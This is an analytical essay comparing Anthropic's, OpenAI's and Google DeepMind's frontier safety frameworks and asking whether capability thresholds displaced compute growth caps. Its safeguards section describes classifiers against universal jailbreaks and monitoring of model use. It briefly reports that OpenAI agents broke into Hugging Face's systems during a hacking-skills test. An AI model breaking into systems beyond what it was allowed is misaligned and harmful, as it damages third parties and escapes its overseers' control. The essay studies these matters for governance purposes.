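The Preparedness team supplies the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, decides. OpenAI specified that its leadership can act without the advisory group, which can't "filibuster" a decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board.

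The board of directors may review or reverse the leadership's decisions, or order a different course. This power attracted attention because the board had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive shortly before. As Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023), the directors could hold back a model even if the company's leaders had deemed it safe. OpenAI also promised to send the board the documents it needed without being asked. But the leadership's decision stands unless the directors intervene, so the arrangement depends on their willingness to overrule the chief executive.

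The same order applied to changes in the framework itself. The advisory group would assess a proposed change, the leadership would approve it, and the board could reverse it, whereas Anthropic's board had to approve changes beforehand. OpenAI promised to document its decisions for its board and staff, but unlike Anthropic, it did not promise to announce changes publicly before making them. The framework provided for independent auditors to check OpenAI's tests and safeguards on a schedule set by the advisory group, or when the leadership or the board asked.

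OpenAI wanted the advisory group to recommend safeguards that were "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety". Pausing deployment or development would be "the last resort", though potentially necessary. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, was to pause by default, and Anthropic promised to plan its finances for a pause, which OpenAI did not. The "last resort" language also fits awkwardly with the cyber scenario, in which OpenAI halts the run first and works out the safeguards afterwards.

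### The intelligence explosion as a threshold

A model counts as "critical" in autonomy if, among other things, it can do AI research without human help. OpenAI's example is a model that finds and validates a 2x improvement in compute efficiency by itself. On the standard estimate of algorithmic progress, the whole field takes eight months to make a gain of that size. OpenAI feared that this ability might set off an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. It warned that the resulting burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

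The page that contains this warning links to OpenAI's February 2023 essay, which also discussed AI that accelerates its own progress. OpenAI wrote there that "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, even if the technical problems of safety didn't require it, because society might need time to adapt. It also raised the possibility of an agreed limit on compute growth. The framework instead sets a threshold for OpenAI's own models. It doesn't limit how quickly OpenAI may approach that threshold, and it includes no plan for slowing down together with other developers.

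The omission matters most at the level just below critical. A model that is "high" in autonomy can do open-ended research engineering, and OpenAI expected it to provide "an immediate speedup for AI research". The company may keep developing such a model, and its researchers may use it, since the framework doesn't count internal use as deployment. OpenAI could therefore obey every rule while its progress accelerated towards the critical threshold, leaving less time to test models and build safeguards just as both became more urgent. A growth cap that counted effective compute would constrain OpenAI during that period. OpenAI thought "high" was tolerable because the improvements might be limited, the model wouldn't have shown that it could sustain them, and it would still lack access to compute. Those were reasonable guesses in 2023, but OpenAI had no way to test them in advance.

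At "critical", the framework is stricter than a cap, because OpenAI cannot develop the model further until safeguards lower its score to "high". It is unclear what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's examples include dividing up access to secrets, restricting a model to trusted users, training it to refuse requests, removing material from its training data and alerting distribution partners. These mostly keep a dangerous model from outsiders, and would do little to slow a runaway process in OpenAI's own research.

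### Google DeepMind's framework and the three policies compared

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own version, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a response to risks beyond those of present-day models. The framework has seven thresholds, called critical capability levels, in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. To set them, the company identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The domains do not include persuasion, and DeepMind left the risk of AI systems acting against humans to future versions.

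Two of the seven levels concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one if its widespread use could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. That would cut the eight-month halving time to under three months. A model reaches the upper level if it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which DeepMind thought might produce "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". Like OpenAI, DeepMind treated the potential to cause an explosion in progress as a capability to test for, and set no limit on the pace itself.

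DeepMind aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported the interval as a sixfold rise in training compute, but DeepMind's text specifies effective compute.

OpenAI wanted to be confident that a model would trigger its early-warning tests before coming within 6x of a critical level in effective compute. That buffer is only as large as the interval between tests. A model that narrowly avoids triggering one test could reach the critical level just as the next is due, whereas Anthropic's figures would leave a 1.5x margin. The tests for fine-tuning progress might catch it earlier, since effective compute that grows 10x a year takes about nine months to rise 6x.

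The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* supports its title best in discussing what happens after an alarm. If the safeguards weren't ready, DeepMind would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. Anthropic could also write new tests after an alarm, but it had to pause training first. Google DeepMind also hadn't decided which safeguards each critical level required. It had drawn up five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, and planned to match them to the capabilities later. It intended to have the framework in operation by early 2025, and expected the risks to arrive well after that.

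According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these were the only three detailed policies that any of the sixteen signatories had published before signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All three companies have since replaced the versions described below.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
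|---|---|---|---|
| Test interval | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | As often as necessary, including after a rise above 2x in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Aim: every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | Aim: 6x in effective compute | No figure; the rules also apply to forecasts | 6x in effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
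| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels; ASL-3 covers misuse and autonomy, with ASL-4 still undefined | Four levels in each of four categories | Seven critical capability levels in four domains |
| What happens when a model crosses one | At a warning sign, training pauses unless the next level's containment measures are ready | At "high", OpenAI hardens security and withholds release until safeguards bring the score to "medium"; at "critical", development waits until they bring it to "high" | At an early warning, if safeguards aren't ready, DeepMind holds deployment or development, or adds protocols such as more precise tests |
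| Who decides | No named decision-maker for a pause; a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and the board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a person he designates, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board may reverse the decision | No named decision-maker |

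## Did these policies push growth caps aside?

By May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published rules about what their models could do, but none had limited how fast its compute could grow. OpenAI had raised the idea of such a limit fifteen months earlier. The policies may have pushed growth caps aside, but the same sequence of events would have occurred if the caps had never had enough support, or if companies had lost interest in them for reasons unrelated to METR's proposal. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at how the policies spread, what people at the time thought the policies were competing with, and what else stood in the way of a cap.

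### From a company's policy to government texts

Governments were already talking about responsible scaling when METR published its account in September 2023. METR cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release by a California state senator. Donelan's department was then preparing the AI Safety Summit, to be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Before the summit, the government asked seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to describe their safety policies in nine areas. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an indefinite halt to progress towards AGI, discusses each area in turn. One area was "responsible capability scaling". The others covered matters such as testing,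 security, labels for AI-generated content and controls on training data. None was about how fast a company intended to grow.

The department also published its own guidance that October, recommending 27 practices for responsible capability scaling. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) describe the term as setting out increasing levels of risk, "roughly corresponding to model size or capabilities", with stricter measures at each level. A limit on absolute size would have fitted that description. They also pick out seven practices that they think any such policy needs, none of which concerns the speed of scaling. The seven include setting risk thresholds, preparing to pause training and telling the government when a model crosses a threshold.

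Their criticisms of Anthropic were also about thresholds. They wanted the company to state the probability of disaster it would tolerate. They found that other industries set the maximum probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a year, and they suspected that Anthropic's levels allowed more risk than that. Their objection was serious, but they accepted the form of the policy and disagreed about where to draw the line.

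In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, Anthropic wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt responsible scaling policies, and it described its own as protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting".

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies on how they test their models for severe risks and respond to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies. The other thirteen had until the following summit, in France in February 2025, to publish theirs. They were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that compared the companies' practices with their new promises, found that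 OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to regular risk assessment, that Google "aims" for it, and that no other company had said anything similar.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies among the twenty signatories. The table combines that count with the list of missing policies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
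|---|---|
| Policy with conditions for halting development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Policy without such conditions | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Some other governance document | IBM, Samsung |
| No policy yet | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Amazon and xAI say when they would hold back a release, but not when they would stop building a model. xAI's published policy therefore gave no conditions for halting a training run of any size, even though xAI carried out the largest run in Epoch AI's summary.

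Lawmakers then adopted the same form. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The passages METR quotes from the two texts contain nothing about a rate of growth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached in mid-2026, but says these still had "weak teeth".

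In under three years, a voluntary policy at one company became something California law requires developers to produce. Growth caps made no comparable progress in that time. This is the best evidence that these policies displaced growth caps, though it shows only that one idea succeeded and the other didn't.

### The dispute of October 2023

Some people suspected at the time that the policies would crowd out stronger measures. They argued about it publicly in the weeks before Bletchley, mostly on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The forum's index for the subject, *Responsible Scaling Policies*, lists seven posts between 14 and 29 October.

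Hubinger (2023), *RSPs are pauses done right*, began this debate. Evan Hubinger disclosed at the start that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and so might as well ask companies to write that condition into their policies. Someone who wants a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that no developer can meet. He thought campaigns for a pause were too vague for companies or governments to act on, while "enact an RSP" was a definite request. He also expected companies to accept the policies more readily because the strict parts apply only to future models, and people give up future gains more easily than present ones. Governments could follow later, he argued, because they are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the companies keep to a standard and the rest charge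 ahead.

Only part of Hubinger's case against a pause also works against a growth cap. A cap isn't vague, since Cleo Nardo had already given one a number and a starting date, and it needs no condition for ending. But Hubinger's point about present and future gains does apply. A cap restricts a fast-growing developer in its first year, while a capability threshold has little effect until a test triggers it. That would have given a company choosing between them a reason to prefer thresholds even if nobody had proposed a pause.

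The first reply to Hubinger argued that the policies were displacing stricter limits. Its writer would have had more sympathy with supporters who said that a moratorium, "a global compute cap", a licensing regime or a federal agency to monitor risks would be great, and that the policies might be useful in the meantime. Instead, the writer complained, ARC Evals (now METR) had placed people who wanted a moratorium at one extreme, opposite those who saw nothing to worry about yet. The writer also argued that the chance of strong regulation depended partly on what respected groups called realistic. If ARC Evals and Anthropic kept calling a moratorium unrealistic, officials would believe them and it would become so. Some people had accused the companies of deliberately diluting the debate, but the writer was "not yet convinced" of this.

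The complaint about ARC Evals was fair. A forum post of 28 September, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, reproduces the group's original description of the policies as "a pragmatic middle ground" between those two camps and one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. One commenter pointed out that a company can only make its promises conditional on the risks it notices. Another suggested that the policies might be sensible for a company or country acting alone but inadequate as a target for global coordination.

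On 26 October ARC Evals replaced the page's "middle ground" heading with "Broad appeal", and now compared the policies with "business as usual". It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, that it had designed the policies as a first step for safety-minded companies rather than for policymakers, and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". In a footnote, METR explains that it made the changes because readers had worried the group would seem to be recommending the policies in place of regulation, or conditional pauses in place of an immediate pause "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". The group's members held varying views on both questions.

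The correction shows that ARC Evals didn't set out to displace regulation, but it is weaker evidence of whether the policies had that effect. Donelan's department had already raised responsible scaling with seven companies when the new wording appeared, and the summit opened six days later.

### What the designers thought about growth limits

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, had answered the critics two days before the correction in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that very good policies might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but that the remaining risk would still be large and voluntary adoption could not replace regulation. He would have had serious reservations if he had thought the policies made regulation harder, but he expected them to make it easier, because they show regulators what companies already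 do and get people used to the idea that safe development may require serious precautions.

He then described what governments should already be doing if they shared his view of the risk. They might require more safeguards before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. Or they might adopt a growth cap and "limit the rate at which effective training compute of frontier models grows", which would let society adjust more gradually and reduce the chance of surprises.

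This is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsible scaling was a rival to growth caps. Christiano, its main designer, recommended both, with companies adopting responsible scaling policies on their own and governments imposing a growth cap on everyone. He had nothing to gain by mentioning a growth limit in a post defending his own proposal, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. But the limit takes up one sentence of that post, and Christiano says he had recently spent his time refining responsible scaling policies and advocating for them. If the policies did displace growth caps, it was probably because someone who thought a cap was reasonable worked on the policies instead.

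Christiano also explained the choice by saying that, in his experience, people discussed voluntary policies in settings where the most likely alternative was less action, not more. Nobody can check that now, and he had a stake in the answer, but the likely alternative is the right thing to ask about. If officials in 2023 would otherwise have done nothing, the policies did very little to push growth caps aside.

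Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get the policies adopted, published *We're Not Ready* the day after ARC Evals' correction. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, including work on chips and algorithms (Karnofsky, 2023). He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He doubted that a coalition would form around the pause he wanted, and saw the policies as a compromise that might bring in people who thought the risks remote, manageable or less urgent than staying ahead of other countries. Once those people agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, others could argue about which conditions those should be. A commenter replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause, so the compromise might be with AI insiders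 more than with the public.

Karnofsky also acknowledged that governments might hold back from regulating, "or simply enshrine RSPs into regulation, rather than taking more ambitious measures". He thought the risk was worth taking. If there was strong political support for regulation, he expected officials to treat the industry's rules as a minimum. If there wasn't, he thought a standard that included conditional pauses would be a major improvement on nothing. California later passed a law that looks much like RSPs enshrined in regulation, since it requires a developer to publish and comply with its own framework. We can't tell from the law alone whether it replaced anything more ambitious.

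In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2023) expected the framework to be "negative by default" because it painted a rosy picture and let companies promise more than they delivered. MIRI's Nate Soares thought it useful for companies to write policies, but "much less important" than other things governments could do. He listed compute thresholds for the companies first, followed by monitoring chips and halting the development of better ones. He also objected that companies would scale up by default unless certain conditions made them stop. He thought they should scale up only if they could show a need to.

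These critics mostly wanted to protect proposals for a halt or a limit on absolute size. The commenter's "global compute cap" and Soares's compute thresholds are fixed ceilings that don't rise each year. In this dispute, Christiano, who was on the other side, was the one who brought up the rate of growth. Growth caps had few committed supporters because they were too strict for a company with a large order of chips and too loose for someone who believed the next model might kill everyone. This was already true in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute answered OpenAI's suggestion by calling for a six-month pause and some of Nardo's readers also wanted a moratorium. If anything took attention away from growth caps first, it was the campaign for a pause.

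### What else stood in the way

OpenAI is the best test of whether these policies displaced growth caps, because it suggested limits on growth in February and May 2023 and published a policy built on capability thresholds that December. In between, it told the British government, in a passage MIRI quotes, that it preferred the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because "we can experience dramatic increases in capability without significant increase in scale", for instance through better algorithms.

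That is a good argument against a cap on raw compute, and OpenAI may have accepted it by May, when the company suggested limiting growth in capability instead. But the argument doesn't apply to the May version, which OpenAI's policy also left out. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had only ever described a limit that the leading developers would agree on together. No such agreement existed, so the company had no limit to put into its policy, but it could adopt thresholds by itself, as Anthropic had.

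An agreement would have been difficult because a developer that slows down loses customers and investors to those that don't, so each would want proof that the others had slowed too. Proof would be hard to get under a cap on effective compute, which every developer would estimate from its own private data. An agreement between rivals to hold back investment is also the kind of arrangement that American antitrust authorities investigate, so the companies could hardly have signed one safely without government backing. Agreement was still difficult when attention returned to pace. In September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were supporting a slowdown, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination even on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported.

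METR's own proposal had the same problem. It let a developer include an exception in its policy. If rivals kept scaling dangerously and the developer had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, it could keep scaling too, as long as it admitted that this was no longer safe and kept pressing governments for limits on everyone. So the policies also ultimately depended on some collective limit, with little explanation of where that limit would come from.

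OpenAI, meanwhile, was seeking far more compute. Early in 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely didn't expect him to raise that much, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Reports of Altman's plans for chips in the Middle East had first appeared after the board crisis of November 2023, so he was apparently pursuing them while OpenAI was finishing its Preparedness Framework.

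Lovely's complaint is that the plan contradicted the February 2023 essay. There OpenAI had argued for reaching AGI sooner partly because this would leave "less of a compute overhang". Building trillions of dollars' worth of chips would make the overhang bigger. Lovely is right about the contradiction, but the passage also shows how weakly the essay supported a cap. A developer that believes in overhangs has a reason not to slow its training runs early, and OpenAI made this argument in the same essay that suggested a limit on growth. (Not everyone accepts the premise. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that the research group AI Impacts had looked for historical cases of a hardware overhang and found none.)

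Even if METR had never published its idea for responsible scaling policies, OpenAI would very probably have kept buying chips, and its two suggestions about limiting growth would have remained suggestions.

### Which reading fits better

The events of 2023 don't support the strong claim that responsible scaling policies replaced growth caps, because nobody who was ready to adopt a cap took a policy in its place. No developer had a growth cap in force, OpenAI had offered neither a number nor a date for one, and the person who did most to design the policies said publicly that governments might limit growth as well.

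The weaker claim that the policies made anyone less likely to draft a growth cap is easier to defend. In the autumn of 2023, a British official looking for something to propose to seven companies could use Anthropic's policy, which had levels, tests, a procedure for pausing and a company already committed to it. The growth cap consisted of a sentence or two in two OpenAI posts and a forum proposal with no means of enforcement. Unsurprisingly, the official guidance, the Seoul commitments and later the California law followed Anthropic's policy. Each of them made a cap less likely, because a government that has just obtained one set of promises from an industry seldom goes straight back to ask for a different kind. Christiano and Karnofsky both expected the policies to lead to stricter regulation, but up to the end of 2025 the new regulation mostly required companies to have a policy.

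## What did capability triggers do that a growth cap could not?

Officials copied Anthropic's policy partly because it was already available, but capability thresholds also had real advantages over a growth cap. Supporters could argue that thresholds account for progress from better methods, that one company can adopt them alone, that they impose little burden while models are harmless, and that they make clear which safeguards a company needs to build. Anthropic and OpenAI triggered thresholds several times between May 2025 and September 2026, so these arguments can be checked against what the companies did.

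### The leak in a cap on raw compute

A cap on raw compute leaves developers free to improve their methods. Suppose a cap lets training compute grow 3x a year and methods also improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 9x a year. Anthropic had promised to retest its models after a 4x increase in effective compute, which would take about seven and a half months at that rate (12 × ln 4 ÷ ln 9). If methods stood still, it would take about fifteen months.

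The size of the leak depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates differ a good deal. The table uses the earlier estimates and adds two more extreme cases.

| Yearly gain from methods | Where the figure comes from | Effective compute under a 3x cap on raw compute | Months to grow 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09x | The 2025 estimate, if the cap ended every gain that depends on more compute | 3.3x a year | 14.0 |
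| 2.1x | The 2025 estimate | 6.3x a year | 9.0 |
| 2.83x | The standard estimate, from 2024 | 8.5x a year | 7.8 |
| 8.4x | Anthropic's rough figures, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training | 25x a year | 5.2 |
| 22.7x | The standard estimate at triple the pace, Google DeepMind's example of a dangerous acceleration | 68x a year | 3.9 |

The top row is too favourable to a cap, because compute would still grow 3x a year and developers would keep some of the gains that depend on it. On the 2025 estimate, the leak would therefore lie between the first two rows. The bottom row shows the opposite danger, that AI systems speed up research while the cap holds compute down. METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace in the year to November 2026, which suggests the older estimates are too low for today, although some of the speedup may come from extra compute.

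On the standard estimate, a developer whose raw compute grows 5x a year (Epoch AI's figure) takes 6.3 months to grow its effective compute 4x. Capping raw compute growth at 3x a year would raise this to 7.8 months, a delay of about six weeks.

A cap on effective compute would avoid this problem, which is why Nardo and Christiano both wanted a limit that counted better methods. But someone would have to measure effective compute, and Anthropic struggled to measure its own. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company used a model's scores on automated tests in risky subjects to judge whether there had been a 4x increase in effective compute. It had no metric for the effect of better fine-tuning, so it retested after six months' worth of improvements. These methods are good enough for scheduling tests, where a mistake means testing a model somewhat early or late. Under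 a cap, the same mistake would stop a training run that the rules allowed, or allow one that they forbade.

A capability test avoids the problem because the tester examines the finished system, however the developer made it. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested it before release and found it roughly level with its predecessor, o3, on tasks that gained little from finding and comparing sources, but better on tasks where this helped. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI raised the product's risk classification partly because of such small improvements, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A regulator who tracked only training compute would have had no reason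 to consider the product's ability to browse the web.

OpenAI wrote in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and gave this as a reason for tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

### Acting alone

A developer that capped its growth on its own would have fallen behind its rivals from the first year. Anthropic adopted capability thresholds on its own and lost much less by it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a review of its first two and a half years under the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself and "at reasonable costs". This is the company's own judgement, but investors don't seem to have disagreed, since Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

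The advantage shrinks at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which concluded that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided that its higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. So a company can act alone on the earlier thresholds, but for the most dangerous models it would need the kind of cooperation that a growth cap needs from the start.

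METR had also hoped that thresholds would appeal to people who disagreed about the risk, because thresholds let development continue until a test finds a danger. This worked well for getting companies to publish policies, but Anthropic had also expected that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In its 2026 review it admitted that this mostly had not happened, because governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and because its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. People who agreed on how to respond to a dangerous model had no shared way to decide whether a model was dangerous.

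The thresholds also required staff before they were triggered. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to need 5 to 10% of its employees, and 5.2% of its workforce was in security or closely related jobs when it activated the standard.

### What each trigger changed

The table lists Anthropic's first activation of ASL-3 and the first time OpenAI classified a model at each of three levels: "High" in biology and chemistry, "High" in cybersecurity, and "Critical".

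| Date | Model and level | What the company had found | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4: ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Better results than earlier models on some weapons-related tests; the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Released with new classifiers and security controls |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent: "High" in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm | Released with two layers of automatic monitoring |
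| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: "High" in cybersecurity | "High" as a precaution | Released, alongside a pilot of special access for security work |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra: "Critical" in cybersecurity | It found unknown flaws in well-defended software and built working attacks from them | OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, and planned to offer its advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers |

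The company concluded that a model had definitely reached the level only in Astra's case. In the other cases, it acted because it couldn't be sure that the model hadn't.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as though it had crossed a capability threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. The threshold here was the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier in 2025, had been far enough below. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did much better on tests that included acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic released it under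 ASL-2.

Anthropic announced the step on 22 May, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic presented it as a precaution and said it might withdraw the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. The preparation was a precaution, since the company had started it after Sonnet 3.7, before any rule required it. But once Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, its own policy no longer allowed it to sell the model under the old safeguards.

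The threshold then shaped what Anthropic built. Biosecurity experts told the company that making such weapons takes a long time and many steps, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. It listed forbidden, borderline and acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained separate language models on them. These classifiers check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, and used slower, more accurate systems to monitor conversations after they took place.

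It introduced more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company time to notice.

Most of the security controls are weak evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, because Anthropic describes many of them as best practice at other security-conscious organisations. In July 2023, two months before its first policy, it wrote about one of the most important, which requires a second person to approve access to the weights. When it published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it noted that many of the measures were "already in place", according to its history of the policy. The limit on outgoing data is more unusual, and Anthropic calls it experimental, but any company with valuable weights has a commercial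 reason to want one.

The classifiers are the strongest evidence. They use extra computing power on every request and sometimes block harmless ones, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to add them for such a narrow danger. It wrote in 2026 that it had developed them to comply with the ASL-3 standard. This is again the company's own account, but the timing and the classifiers' drawbacks support it.

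The capability threshold determined which safeguards Anthropic had to build, but Anthropic wrote those requirements itself and changed them just before it had to meet them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor.

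Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI had little direct evidence that ChatGPT agent did this. In one trial, people with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax and abrin, a poison. On abrin, those with ChatGPT agent scored 50.5% and those without it scored 44.7%. On anthrax, the scores were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The trial was large enough to detect only a big effect, and it did not detect one. OpenAI still classified the product as "High", reasoning that its previous models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it.

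Some news coverage left out that distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI had said it couldn't establish. By contrast, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a good example for other developers because OpenAI had classified a system as "High" without definitive evidence.

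OpenAI's policy required strong safeguards before release. One model checked whether each conversation concerned biology, and if it did, a second, more careful model decided whether the user should see the answer. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, and OpenAI patched them. Some protection would have existed without the classification, because OpenAI had trained its earlier models to refuse dangerous requests. On difficult prompts written by biosafety experts, o4-mini, which OpenAI had not rated "High", responded safely 78% of the time, compared with 88% for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's monitoring of every conversation is harder to explain without the policy, although Anthropic had put similar classifiers on Opus 4 two months earlier and OpenAI might have wanted to match them.

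After that, the "High" classification became common. OpenAI used nearly the same words to classify the reasoning version of GPT-5. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating the models behind its standard ChatGPT service, including the default for free users, as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. The classification set the safeguards these models had to have but didn't prevent their release to the public.

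The evidence about the February 2026 classification is thin. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reported Altman's announcement and a pilot programme to give security specialists trusted access. OpenAI later wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks with each release since then. When it tested attempts to bypass these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that sells coding tools has its own reasons not to help hackers, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the policy.

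Astra is a clearer case, but OpenAI had two overlapping reasons to act. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in, was "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly separates the effects of the two events. The break-in led OpenAI to pause some training and isolate its research systems better. Because of the finding about Astra, it also began to monitor every use of the model with tools, applied its strictest security to all Astra work, and paused any work that didn't yet meet that standard.

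OpenAI would surely have tightened its security after a break-in whatever its policy, but under a different policy it might not have singled out Astra, a model that hadn't attacked anyone. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power of the activity it monitored, and said the new security standards as a whole had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

### Dangers that nobody tests for

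The best reply from supporters of a growth cap is that a threshold protects people only from dangers that somebody has thought of and can test for. A cap slows AI development as a whole, which gives people more time to prepare for the other dangers.

OpenAI made this limit explicit in 2025. It would track a category of capability, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the danger met five conditions: it had to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. These conditions exclude dangers that nobody knows how to measure and harms that build up slowly and can be undone. OpenAI also kept a list of subjects for further research, but persuasion, one of its four original categories, was neither tracked nor on that list.

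Anthropic had similar gaps. When it activated ASL-3, it had no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them as something to keep assessing, because it wasn't yet clear where to set a threshold or which safeguards should follow from crossing it. Within sixteen months, OpenAI gave a model its first "Critical" rating in any category, for cybersecurity.

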